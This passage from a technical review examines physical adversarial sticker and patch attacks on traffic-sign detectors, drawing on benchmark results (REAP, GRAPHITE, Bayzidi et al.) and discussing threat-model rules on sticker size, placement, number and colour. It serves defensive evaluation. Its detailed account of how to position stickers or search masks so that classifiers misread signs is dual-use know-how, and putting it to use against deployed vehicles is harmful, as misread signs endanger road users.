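| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 35.4% | 62.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0% | 22.5% | 27.1% | 57.7% |
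| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

On the undefended detectors, the small patch adds 11 to 18 percentage points. Doubling its area adds only 3 to 9 more, while going from there to two large stickers adds another 27 to 30. That last step doubles the area and also splits it between two stickers, which can cover parts of the sign that one sticker leaves uncovered. The experiment can't separate these two effects, and the table has no size-matched control, so the larger increase isn't clear evidence of a threshold between 19% and 37% of a stop sign.

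Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than researchers had believed. That seems right for the 10-inch patch, but with the two large stickers every undefended detector fails on at least half of the signs. They point out that earlier successful attacks on stop signs used stickers of about the same total area, and that such stickers are plainly visible. Their conclusion therefore depends on the judgement, about people rather than detectors, that a conspicuous sticker is less of a threat.

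The detectors seem to do worse on the simplified version of the benchmark, which has 11 groups of signs. According to the paper's text, the small patch increases false negatives there by 8 to 12 points, but the figures in its table imply an increase of 23 to 32 points. The table is probably more reliable, because its attack success rates (28% to 39%) fit the larger increase.

### Artificial signs exaggerate the threat

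Before REAP, many researchers tested patches on a clean drawing of a sign pasted onto a background photograph. Hingun and colleagues reproduced that method with one drawing for each group of signs, placed at random positions and rotated by up to 15°. They used 50 backgrounds to make the patches and 2,000 for each group to test them. They compared the attack success rates with those on real signs from the simplified version.

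| Patch | Detector | Artificial signs | Real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 × 10 inches | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| 10 × 10 inches | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Results on artificial signs overstate the small patch's success by 29 to 50 percentage points and the large stickers' success by 13 to 18. The gap is smaller for the large stickers partly because their success on artificial signs is already close to 100%. A size limit based on artificial signs would therefore be too strict, because it would treat small patches as far more dangerous than they are on real photographs.

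Tests on artificial signs overstate the patch's success on real ones by an amount that varies with the sign's shape, so no simple discount corrects the error. Against Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 98.8% of artificial circles but 26.2% of real ones, and on 99.9% of artificial small diamonds but 89.1% of real ones.

Artificial signs can also make a defence look worse than it is. Against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 43.9% of artificial signs and 5.1% of real ones.

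### Why lighting matters so much

Much of the difference comes from lighting. In a digital drawing, black is completely black (0) and white completely white (1), but in a photograph of a sign the darkest and lightest areas are usually closer together. For each sign, Hingun and colleagues compute

P′ = αP + β,

where P is a colour value in the patch and P′ its value in the photograph. They set β to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and α to the difference between the 80th and the 20th. If those percentiles are 0.6 and 0.2, then α is 0.4 and β is 0.2. Black in the patch becomes 0.2, white becomes 0.6, and the patch has lost 60% of its contrast.

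Leaving this step out raised the attack success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective transform had a much smaller effect. The results of two tests with same-sized patches can therefore differ as much as if the sizes were different, just because one test pastes the patch in at full contrast.

In tests by Hingun and colleagues, adding more colour variation to EOT did little to overcome this. With random colour changes (colour jitter) at three strengths during optimization, the false negative rate of Faster R-CNN stayed between 15.5% and 16.1%, against 15.4% without jitter. Random noise made no real difference either, and the adversarially trained YOLOF and DINO also responded about the same as before.

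The two findings are compatible. The five images that the algorithm uses to build the patch already include realistic lighting, so jitter may add little that is new. Variation during optimization also cannot restore contrast that the light on the street has removed. This test left out the errors that a printer introduces, so it does not show that colour variation is useless in general.

### What adversarial training achieved

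For the defended detectors in the table of false negative rates, the researchers generated a separate patch for each training image and put it at a random position to keep the detector from learning to associate patches with one place.

The defence works well against the 10-inch patch, which raises the false negative rates of Faster R-CNN and YOLOF by only 0.7 and 1.5 points. With the two large stickers, Faster R-CNN misses or misclassifies 13.9% of signs, and YOLOF 57.7%. A claim that adversarial training protects a sign detector would therefore need to specify the patch size and the detector.

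It is less clear how defending a detector affects its performance on clean images. In their conclusion, Hingun and colleagues report a loss of about 5 points of mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many signs a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. But in the table for the 100 types of sign, all three defended detectors score slightly or clearly higher on clean images than the undefended ones.

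Oddly, after adversarial training, DINO fails on only 1.8% of signs with the small patch but on 9.4% of signs without any patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to some of the patches used in training. Perhaps it learned to treat a patch as evidence that a sign is present.

A failure rate of 1.8% can't be the highest that a small patch could cause. An attacker could print the sign's own colours and symbols on the sticker, leaving the sign looking almost unchanged. The detector would then presumably fail on about 9.4% of signs, as it does without a patch. The attack algorithm caused fewer failures than this trivial option, so it fell well short of finding the best patch within the limits.

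The researchers were surprised by the strength of the defence and tried to break it in other ways. In the simplified version of the benchmark, they optimized a separate patch for every sign, which gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0% on the defended Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% on YOLOF and from 0.1% to 2.7% on DINO. Patches made against other detectors mostly did less harm. The researchers describe the sign-by-sign result as an upper bound on any attack's success, but that holds only if the algorithm finds the best patch for each sign. In their conclusion, they more cautiously call the robustness of the defended detectors a tentative finding that needs further research before anyone can have full confidence in it.

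### Size experiments since 2023

REAP appeared in 2023 and uses detectors that are older than that. Newer experiments confirm that larger patches usually do more harm, and they add detail about defences and distance. But most of them use other objects or measure patch size against other reference areas, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the REAP table.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences against 13 kinds of attack on pedestrian detectors, using 94,000 images. Many of these defences look for the patch and then erase or paint over it. As patches grew, the defences got better at finding them, but the detectors got worse at finding people. This is probably because removing a patch does not restore what was behind it, and a larger patch hides more. If the same holds for signs, a defence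 could locate every sticker and the car could still be unable to read the sign.

In the clothing experiment, one defence stopped working altogether as the patch grew, although its design did not assume any particular patch size. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* kept every patch at 300 by 300 printed pixels while enlarging it. Otherwise, a larger patch would also have given the algorithm more pixels to choose, and the experiment could not have separated the two advantages.

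The algorithm in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small square patch on an everyday photograph and enlarges it only when the attack stops making progress. The attacker sees only the detector's confidence scores. To succeed, a patch must lower the detector's confidence in the original object by at least 0.25 and bring it to 0.10 or less.

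Against YOLOv5, 20% to 30% of attacks had succeeded by the time the patch was 40 pixels wide, 45% to 50% by 80 pixels and 65% to 70% by 160 pixels. Patches of those widths cover 0.9%, 3.7% and 14.8% of the image, so increasing the area sixteenfold roughly tripled the success rate. Attacks on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector, were somewhat less successful, with a rate of about 60% at the largest size.

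The paper also reports 89.7% success against Faster R-CNN with patches that typically covered 0.9% of the image. This figure is hard to interpret because the same table gives a confidence drop of 0.075 for that detector, far below the 0.25 that a success is supposed to require.

A patch that was 160 pixels wide from the start succeeded against YOLOS on 55.4% of images, compared with 59.1% for the growing patch. Extra area can't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can fill the added space with whatever was there before. The difference must therefore come from the search, which typically queried the detector 290 times for the growing patch and only 35 times for the fixed one. A tester who finds that a larger patch does less harm should suspect the attack algorithm before crediting the detector.

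How well a patch of a given size works depends on distance. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes printed patches 45, 60 and 75 cm wide, placed under a traffic light. The 45 cm patch stopped hiding the red light as the distance increased, while the two larger patches performed about equally well at all the distances tested.

In Yuan and Zhang's size comparison, which used reconstructed scenes, larger patches generally succeeded more often, but patches of every size became less effective outside a favourable range of distances and at steep viewing angles. Round and square patches performed similarly.

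### Does area alone predict the harm?

REAP can be used to test directly how attack success rate varies with the fraction of the sign covered, because its simplified version puts the same 10-inch patch on signs of different shapes and sizes. The area fraction is the patch's area divided by the area of the standard sign. The table leaves out diamonds and pentagons because their area can't be calculated from the listed width and height alone.

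| Type of sign | Share of sign face | Success against Faster R-CNN | Success against DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rectangle | 6% | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| Octagon | 9% | 27.7% | 2.0% |
| Triangle, point down | 10% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Circle | 15% | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| Square | 18% | 80.1% | 92.3% |
| Triangle, point up | 18% | 65.7% | 11.1% |
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% | 49.5% |

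Attacks tend to succeed more often when the patch covers a larger share of the sign. The three types of sign with the largest covered share have the highest success rates against Faster R-CNN. Across sign types, the rank correlation between covered share and success rate is about 0.6 for Faster R-CNN and 0.5 for DINO, where 1 means the two rankings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

A patch's area alone is a poor predictor of whether it will fool a detector. At about 18% of the sign's face, the patch defeats DINO on 92.3% of squares but only 11.1% of upright triangles. At 9%, it succeeds on 41.4% of medium rectangles but only 2.0% of octagons. The detector also matters, since the same patch size on upright triangles works six times as often against Faster R-CNN as against DINO.

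Some of this spread comes from how the simplified version defines its groups. If a detector reports a small rectangle as a medium one, that counts as an error, even though the difference would hardly matter to a driver. Groups that closely resemble others may therefore look more vulnerable than they are. Smaller signs also tend to occupy fewer pixels in a photograph, so they are harder to recognize even without a patch. For these reasons, the table can't give a reliable success rate for each shape, and a single curve of harm against area would mislead.

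Experiments that hold the size fixed also suggest that a patch's effect depends on its position. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), which includes tests on German signs, moving a patch to the region that most influenced the classifier raised the attack's success at both sizes tested. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* compares two ready-made patterns, each 50 by 50 pixels, at every position in the image. One did better at the most favourable 40% or so of positions, and the other did better at the rest.

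Even a fixed share of the sign face doesn't determine how large a sticker appears to the camera. A sticker that covers 9.3% of a 36-inch stop sign is 10 inches wide and spans about 20 pixels at 25 metres with the camera described above. On a 24-inch sign, the same share allows a 6.7-inch sticker, which spans about 13 or 14 pixels and so has less than half as many pixels for its pattern. The sign itself also looks smaller, so it isn't obvious which sticker would do more harm. To compare them, a tester would need the share of the face, the physical size of the sign and the distance of the camera.

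## Where on the sign may stickers go, and how many?

A sticker that covers 9% of a stop sign hides little more than one letter, but one that covers 9% of a speed limit sign can hide the only digit that distinguishes 30 from 80. A threat model therefore has to specify where on the sign the attacker may put stickers and how many are allowed, as well as their total area.

### Four families of placement mask

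The simplest placement mask allows changes anywhere on the sign face, as in the poster attack by Eykholt and colleagues. This mask needs a limit on the area or strength of the changes, because otherwise the attacker can replace the whole sign.

A fixed mask sets where stickers may go before the attack begins. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* attacked stop signs using the same small rectangles as Eykholt and colleagues, and optimized only the colours inside them. Fixed regions make it easier to compare defences, but a mask that suits one sign may not suit another. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) used the published stop-sign regions to attack seven other types of sign. The attack did so poorly that they left it out of their comparison.

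A fixed mask can also coincide with the symbol. On a right-turn sign, Eykholt and colleagues allowed changes only to the arrow and kept them faint. The classifier read the sign as a stop sign in 11 of 15 photographs and gave some other wrong answer in the remaining four.

In the third family, the attack algorithm chooses the region. RP2 does this partly by hand, with a person drawing the mask around the most sensitive areas. Other algorithms try many positions and keep the most harmful one, or optimize position and pattern together. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) points out a weakness of joint optimization in an earlier method. A pattern made for one position often works only nearby, so the patch can't move far without losing its effect, and the algorithm may never reach the best position.

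Masks in the fourth family leave the symbol uncovered. Ji and colleagues, for example, confine the patch to the sign's edge. A pattern can still cause errors without covering anything a person needs to read. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, attacked a licence plate reader by changing only the frame around the plate, so every character stayed visible. The reader got one plate wrong in 82.5% of 40 photographs and another in 67.5%. Traffic sign classifiers work differently, so these rates don't carry over to them.

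The choice of family affects what a test result means. If a system resists every patch of up to 10% of the sign face at any position, it also resists every such patch inside a fixed mask, but a system that resists every such patch inside the mask may still fail when the patch is elsewhere on the sign.

### Why position can matter more than pattern

A 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign differ only in the first digit. If a sticker covers that digit completely, the two signs look identical, and no classifier can tell them apart from the image. If n equally common speed limit signs differ only in the covered region, the best possible accuracy on them is 1/n, whatever pattern the sticker carries.

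Requiring the system to read the sign correctly makes no sense for a sticker like that, because a driver couldn't read the sign either. But a tester can reasonably ask that the system report the sign as unreadable instead of guessing.

Position also matters when the sticker covers only part of what identifies an object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* tested ready-made patterns on everyday photographs. One pattern, covering 5% of the photograph, fooled a standard network (ResNet-50) on 39% of images when placed at random and on 46% when a segmentation model chose the position. But on 84% of images, at least one position worked.

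A version 10 pixels wide still worked in at least one position on 69% of images. The paper says it covers about 2% of the image, but it covers 100 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%. The success rates of 14% to 27% given earlier for 2% patches therefore apply to much smaller patches.

The 84% and 69% overstate what someone with a printed sticker could do, because they allow a different position for every photograph, while a real sticker stays in one place as the car approaches. Still, the gap between 46% and 84% shows that a sensible rule for choosing the position can fall well short of the worst case. *Seeing Isn't Believing* reports a more extreme example, using patches placed at the peak of a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most influence a network. This usually worked better than placing them in the centre, but against one vision transformer a small patch succeeded on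 98% of images when centred and only 33% when placed at the peak. The map came from a different network, which may be why its peak was a poor position.

Plain stickers can fool a classifier if they are in the right position. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for one position where the same black or white rectangles would make a classifier misread a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. They overlaid the outlines of the three signs and tried every position in the area they shared, using one or two stickers with widths and heights from 5% to 50% of the sign's. At the best position for each colour combination, the classifier misread all three signs in almost every case, most often as a pedestrian crossing.

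This is weak evidence about how often such an attack would work. Etim and Szefer used one photograph of each of three signs, and they chose the sticker position using the same photographs on which they reported the result. The classifier was LISA-CNN, the small network from the RP2 experiments, and the stickers were digital. Some were very large. The single black sticker that produced the most confident errors measured 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions, so it covered a fifth of the rectangle around the sign.

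### Ordinary stickers on five German signs

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*. They studied ordinary stickers of the kind people put on signs as vandalism, with no optimized patterns. They trained 11 networks from five design families on the GTSRB images and tested them on five types of sign: 30 km/h, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing.

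The researchers matched each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to the photograph, because a bright, sharp sticker on a dark, blurred photograph could cause errors that would never occur on the road. They then compared three ways of choosing the sticker's position.

For random placement, the researchers chose the stickers and their positions at random. They repeated this 100 times for each experiment and checked that the stickers had covered every part of the sign at some point.

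Saliency placement calculated how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the network's score for the sign, and put the sticker where the effect was strongest. It then excluded that area and a margin around it before placing the next sticker.

Monte Carlo placement tried each sticker in the collection at 100 random positions. It kept the sticker and position that most increased the network's average error over all the images, then searched for the next sticker with the earlier ones still in place. Because this search is greedy, it can miss a pair of stickers that raise the error substantially only when combined.

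Bayzidi and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy with up to five random stickers, covering up to 20% of the sign. Monte Carlo placement did the most harm on every type of sign. On the children crossing sign, two or three well-placed stickers brought accuracy close to zero. Saliency placement covered about the same area as Monte Carlo placement but did less harm, so area doesn't explain the difference. Position alone may not explain it either, because the Monte Carlo search also chose which sticker to use.

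Random stickers can look harmless even when a search over random positions does a lot of damage. Suppose that a sticker causes an error at 5% of positions. Five random stickers, if they act independently, then cause an error about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), but a search that tries 100 random positions finds at least one harmful position in 99.4% of cases (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A test with random stickers can therefore show how a system copes with typical vandalism, but very little about how it copes with an attacker who chooses the position.

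Vulnerability depended heavily on the type of sign. The 30 km/h sign was the most vulnerable, which Bayzidi and colleagues attribute to the digit 3, the only feature that distinguishes it from the other speed limit signs. The stop sign was the most robust. Its word spans the whole face and no other sign in the GTSRB collection has a similar shape, so the Monte Carlo searches on different networks did not converge on any one feature.

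The harmful positions also carried over from one network to another. Stickers the search chose for ResNet-18, the most vulnerable network, reduced the average accuracy of the other ten to about 32% across the five signs. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the target model to find an effective position. The transfer makes sense if the important region depends more on how the sign differs from other signs than on the network classifying it. This leads the researchers to a design rule that if a system reports a 30 km/h limit, a 3 should be visible in the image.

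### The same stickers on the road

For the field test, the researchers put stickers on real signs and drove towards them from 50 metres away, filming with a phone on the dashboard. They compared the Monte Carlo stickers with RP2 and with the adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues. The table gives the networks' average accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful attack. The last column gives the average share of the sign each method covered.

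| Stickers on the sign | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.85% | 100% | 100% | 99.64% | 100% | 0% |
| RP2 | 29.22% | 67.12% | 100% | 71.95% | 1.13% | 19.9% |
| Adversarial patch | 100% | 99.37% | 100% | 100% | 99.37% | 23.96% |
| Ordinary stickers, Monte Carlo placement | 0.71% | 2.59% | 100% | 5.15% | 0.7% | 18.06% |

The ordinary stickers did the most harm even though they covered the least area. The adversarial patch, which covered the most, had almost no effect. On these signs, neither the area covered nor the presence of an optimized pattern was a good predictor of harm.

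Testing every combination of network, sign and method on the road would have taken too long, so the researchers picked two networks by hand for each sign, or three for the children crossing sign. The averages don't show how the other networks would have done.

The stop sign result also differs from RP2's original success on stop signs, but those experiments used older, smaller networks, and RP2 had optimized the stickers for each one. The 100% in the table means only that these particular stickers failed against two networks, so it doesn't establish that stop signs are safe in general.

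### What the coverage figure measures

Bayzidi and colleagues define coverage as

C = |m ∩ o| / |m ∪ o|,

where m is the area of the sign, o is the area of all the stickers, and the bars stand for the size of an area. The top of the fraction is the part of the sign under stickers. The bottom is the total area that the sign and the stickers occupy together.

If every sticker lies completely on the sign, the numerator of C is the stickers' area and the denominator is the sign's area, so C equals the plain area fraction. For a 1,000 cm² sign with 200 cm² of stickers, both are 20%. If 50 cm² of the stickers extends past the sign's edge, the numerator falls to 150 cm² and the denominator rises to 1,050 cm², so C is 14.3%. The stickers then hide 15% of the sign, and their total area is still 20% of the sign's area.

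A limit on C would therefore be slightly too loose for stickers that overhang the edge. Requiring stickers to stay within the sign fixes this. Where stickers overlap, C includes the shared area only once, which correctly measures how much of the sign is hidden.

The researchers take a lower C to mean a stronger attack. This is reasonable only when comparing attacks that do about the same amount of harm, because a sign without stickers has a C of zero.

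### Did RP2 work by covering the symbol?

After inspecting the field results, Bayzidi and colleagues concluded that RP2's partial success came from placing stickers over important features of the sign, and that the optimized pattern contributed little. If so, a defence designed to recognize adversarial patterns would miss the main cause of the errors.

The field results make this plausible. Ordinary stickers covered slightly less area than RP2's and did more harm on every sign where either method worked, so stickers clearly don't need a pattern to do harm. RP2's pattern may still have contributed, because the ordinary stickers were in different places, and RP2's stickers might have done less harm in the same positions without it. The original RP2 experiments can't show whether it did, since Eykholt and colleagues reported no control with plain stickers.

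Testing the claim would take four sets of stickers of the same size and shape on the same sign. The table shows what the claim predicts.

| Position | Optimized pattern | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|
| RP2's chosen regions | Many errors | About as many errors |
| Regions away from the symbol | Few errors | Few errors |

The pattern would matter in RP2's regions if the optimized stickers caused clearly more errors there than the plain ones. If optimized stickers placed away from the symbol also caused many errors, the pattern could work without covering any important part of the sign.

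In this experiment, the algorithm would need to optimize a new pattern for each position, because a pattern made for one part of the sign may fail elsewhere simply because it was moved. The plain stickers would also need to come in several colours, because a single colour might make covering part of the sign look more or less harmful than it is. Etim and Szefer found that the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers grew steadily with the size of a black sticker, but rose and then fell with the size of a white one.

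### Searching for the mask as well as the pattern

Monte Carlo placement moves around stickers whose shapes are already fixed. GRAPHITE, the method of Feng and colleagues, searches for the mask itself. It looks for a mask M and a colour change δ that minimize

λ‖M‖₀ − E_t [ F(t(x + M · δ)) = y* ].

Here ‖M‖₀ is the number of pixels in the mask. The expression in brackets is 1 if the classifier F gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer y* and 0 otherwise, so its average over the transformations t is the share of simulated views in which the attack works. The weight λ sets the trade-off between this success rate and a smaller mask. Unlike RP2's size penalty, ‖M‖₀ counts how many pixels change at all, which is much closer to a limit on sticker area.

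Finding the best mask exactly is impractical. The number of possible masks grows exponentially with the size of the grid, and Feng and colleagues prove that a general version of the problem is NP-complete, a class of problems with no known fast method of solution. GRAPHITE therefore uses shortcuts. Its main version needs only the classifier's final answer, without confidence scores or access to the weights, and works as follows:

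1. It covers the whole sign with a picture of the target sign, such as a 30 km/h sign laid over a stop sign.
2. It cuts out one small square of this picture at a time and measures how much the attack weakens. Squares whose removal makes little difference go to the front of the list.
3. It removes a large group of squares from the front of the list at once, keeping the share of successful views at 85% or more if it can.
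4. It goes through the remaining squares individually and removes each one whose removal improves the formula above, as long as the share stays above 65%.
5. It keeps the finished mask and adjusts the colours inside it to make the attack work in more views.

Feng and colleagues ran this attack on all 1,806 pairs of different signs among the 43 types in GTSRB. The masks covered 16.6% of the image on average, and the attacks worked in 77.8% of simulated views. Each attack needed about 126,000 queries to the classifier. When the mask could extend beyond the sign, the average mask size fell to 14.4% and the success rate rose to 86.7%. Keeping stickers on the sign face therefore makes the attack only slightly harder.

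Mask sizes vary widely around these averages, depending on the pair of signs. Changing a 30 into an 80 took 18 of the 1,024 pixels in the 32-by-32 grid, changing an 80 into a 30 took 13, and changing a stop sign into a 30 took 88. If each sign fills the grid, these masks cover about 2% of the face of the speed limit signs and 10% of the stop sign. A limit of 5% of the sign face would allow both speed limit attacks and exclude this attack on the stop sign, although a better search might find a smaller mask.

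When signs are this similar, an adversarial attack is hard to distinguish from a forged sign. Turning a 3 into an 8 mostly means closing its two gaps, so a driver might also read the altered sign as 80. A tester would have to check how people read the altered signs before blaming the classifier.

GRAPHITE also has a white-box version, which starts with a mask covering the whole sign and repeatedly removes the least useful squares. For 84 of 90 pairs of signs, it found an attack that worked in more than 80% of simulated views, with masks that covered 6.35% of the image on average. An ordinary square patch covering 6.88% did so for only 4 pairs. Being able to choose the mask's shape and position evidently helps a great deal, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit because GRAPHITE tried the square patch only in the centre and the four corners of the image, and the corners usually lie outside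 a road sign.

Printed stickers designed to make the classifier label a real stop sign as a 30 km/h limit also succeeded in 201 of 210 photographs, taken from 14 positions in three kinds of light, and in 39 of 40 frames from a drive-by video. The classifier was the one that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked on German signs, so the result is weak evidence about newer networks.

GRAPHITE's most useful feature for setting bounds is an optional limit on the size of the mask. The algorithm removes squares until the mask is below the limit, and if it can't get there, it increases λ and tries again. A tester could use this to search for the most harmful region within a stated area, but the search is a heuristic. When the researchers replaced the careful ordering of squares with a random one, the masks grew by only about 3% and the success rate fell by 1.4 percentage points. Many different masks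 apparently work about equally well, so the one GRAPHITE returns is unlikely to be the only dangerous one or the smallest.

### Redesigning the signs

All these attacks are easier when signs differ only in a small region. Shua and colleagues propose changing the signs. They kept the outer shapes, which show drivers whether a sign is a warning or a prohibition, and looked for symbols and colours that would be harder to attack.

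They collected five alternative versions of the symbol from the internet for each of seven types of sign, including no overtaking, slippery road and children. For each sign in turn, their algorithm trained classifiers on attacked images with each version and kept the version that gave the highest accuracy under attack. A second stage continued training the classifier while adjusting the colour of each symbol in small steps to reduce errors on attacked images.

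The attack used four stickers that together covered about 5% of the image. A classifier that had already gone through adversarial training correctly identified 67.53% of attacked signs with the original sign designs and 83.86% with the new ones. Its accuracy on clean signs also rose slightly, from 95.81% to 97.11%. A smaller network improved more under attack, from 45.28% to 69.86%.

Most of the gain came from the colours, probably because a colour fills the whole symbol, so any part left visible helps to identify the sign. The outline of a truck or a bicycle is recognizable only when enough of it shows. Random colours did worse than the optimized ones, so giving each symbol its own colour isn't enough.

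In an online study with 108 participants, those who saw the standard designs identified 94% of the images correctly and those who saw the designs optimized against stickers identified 93%, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the participants had just studied a legend and could take their time, unlike a driver who sees an unfamiliar sign at speed.

Shua and colleagues say the method is not ready for use on roads. Seven types of sign are a small part of any national system, the stickers were digital, and the researchers had not yet considered colour-blind drivers. The seven types also exclude speed limits, where the problem is worst. A digit can't be swapped for a different symbol, so a redesign would have to rely on colour or another feature that repeats the number's meaning elsewhere on the sign.

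### How many stickers?

Dividing the same area among several stickers can make an attack stronger. Shua and colleagues compared attacks with the same total area and found that four stickers consistently did more harm than one. Part of this advantage may come from the defence they attacked, which was trained against only single stickers. The REAP experiments with two large stickers did not control for total area.

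Some defences depend on there being only one sticker. PatchGuard, which is proven to resist a single patch within set limits, uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A single patch can then affect only a few features, and must raise them to suspiciously high values to change the answer. Feng and colleagues attacked PatchGuard with GRAPHITE on small photographs of everyday objects, using changes scattered over the image. Across 50 pairs of images, the attacks worked in 72.5% of simulated views on average, and one needed only 10 altered pixels. These results are consistent with PatchGuard's proof, which covers only a single patch, but they show that such a proof may give little assurance against an attacker with several stickers.

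A threat model can restrict the number of stickers in four ways, each of which leaves a large gap when used alone. The table shows what each rule would still allow on a round sign 60 cm across, with a face of 2,827 cm².

| Only rule | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| At most two stickers | Cover the whole sign with two half-discs |
| Total area of at most 10% | Use one square 17 cm wide, or 100 squares 1.7 cm wide |
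| No single sticker larger than 5% | Cover the whole sign with many stickers |
| At least 4 cm between stickers | Cover the whole sign with one sticker |

A limit on the number of stickers has no effect unless their total area is also limited. Limiting the total area alone does constrain the attacker, but it allows very different attacks, from one block over a digit to 100 small squares spread over every feature of the sign. A defence that handles the single block may fail against the squares. For the camera assumed earlier, each small square would be less than a pixel wide at 50 metres and would only tint the sign slightly, but at 10 metres it would be about 3 pixels wide.

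If a sign may have at most N stickers, each covering at most a share a of its area, together they can cover at most N × a of the sign. A separate limit on the total area matters only if it is lower than this. For example, two stickers of at most 5% each can cover at most 10% of the sign, so a limit on the total would have to be below 10% to make a difference.

Even these rules together don't prevent stickers from joining up. Suppose the first digit of a speed limit fits in a rectangle 12 cm wide and 21 cm high, about 9% of the face. Under a limit of 5% per sticker, two stickers placed edge to edge, each 12 cm wide and 11 cm high, could hide the digit completely, because each covers only 4.7% of the face. With a minimum spacing of 4 cm, a strip across the digit would stay visible, about a fifth of its height. Only an experiment could show whether the visible strip is enough to read the digit.

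An attacker can ignore a minimum spacing between stickers, so requiring one makes the test easier without making the road safer. A minimum spacing is more useful for defining what counts as one sticker. If stickers closer than 4 cm count as a single sticker, the pair over the digit becomes one sticker of about 9% and exceeds a 5% limit. The threat model then explicitly excludes coverings of that size, and a tester who considers them realistic has to raise the limit for a single sticker.

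The same definition covers a transparent sheet with several printed areas. Counting the opaque areas, and treating those close together as one, gives a number that reflects what the camera sees, whereas counting sheets would give one sticker.

Each additional sticker also makes the allowed set much harder to check. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, one patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 784 possible positions, while two patches have about 307,000 possible pairs, so both proofs and searches take more computation. A tester who can't examine every combination could start with one sticker at every position, then add others one at a time, as Bayzidi and colleagues did. The tester would keep the total area fixed so that any extra harm comes from the number of stickers.

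## Which colours and materials can the attacker use?

A sticker's outline and position determine which part of a sign it covers, and its colours and material affect what the camera records there. Researchers often call their patches printable, but they use the word for three different constraints.

| Constraint | Which colours it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Any colour with red, green and blue values in the normal range | Whether any printer can produce the colour |
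| Closeness to a palette | Preferably colours near those on a list | Whether the list fits the printer in use |
| Measured gamut | Colours that someone has printed and measured | What another printer, material or light would do |

### Clipping to the RGB range

A computer stores a colour as three numbers for red, green and blue (RGB), usually from 0 to 255. Clipping keeps each number in that range, so a value of 270 becomes 255. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) clipped their patches at every optimization step and stated that this guarantees compatibility with standard colour printers and displays. They designed the patches for bus shelters and billboards, to attack driving models that combine image recognition with a language model.

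An attacker can use any RGB value on a screen, including a digital billboard, but not in print. A screen emits light, while ink only removes some of the light that the paper would otherwise reflect, so a printer can't match a screen's most vivid colours. It substitutes duller ones, and the printed patch then differs from the one the algorithm optimized. Fernandez and colleagues tested only in a driving simulator, so their success rates of 72% to 86%, against the models for which they had optimized the patches, don't account for any loss from printing.

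Clipping is less of a problem in a proof than in a search. The certified accuracy that Saxena and colleagues report covers a patch in any RGB colours, including every colour a camera could record from a printed sticker. A search may produce a patch in colours that print badly. That patch may then fail when printed even though a different one, in printable colours, would have worked, and the tester would overestimate the system's safety.

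### How the non-printability score works

RP2 took its non-printability score (NPS) from an earlier attack that fooled face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames. P is a list of printable colours, and R(δ) is the set of different colours in the patch. As Eykholt and colleagues define it,

NPS = Σ_{p̂ ∈ R(δ)} Π_{p′ ∈ P} |p̂ − p′|.

For each colour p̂ in the patch, the algorithm multiplies together the distances from p̂ to all the printable colours. It then adds up these products. If p̂ is itself printable, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero.

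Suppose that black (0, 0, 0) and white (1, 1, 1) are the only printable colours, with RGB values now running from 0 to 1. Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is about 0.87 from each, so it scores 0.75. Dark grey (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is about 0.17 from black and 1.56 from white, so it scores about 0.27. The penalty therefore pushes dark grey towards black, as it should.

The problem is that a longer list of printable colours can lower a colour's score without containing a closer match. Mid-grey is 0.87 from pure red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow, the same distance as from black and white. Adding those six colours to the list lowers its score from 0.75 to 0.32. The eyeglass attack used a list of thirty colours. If each were 0.5 from the colour being scored, the score would be 0.5³⁰, or about one billionth.

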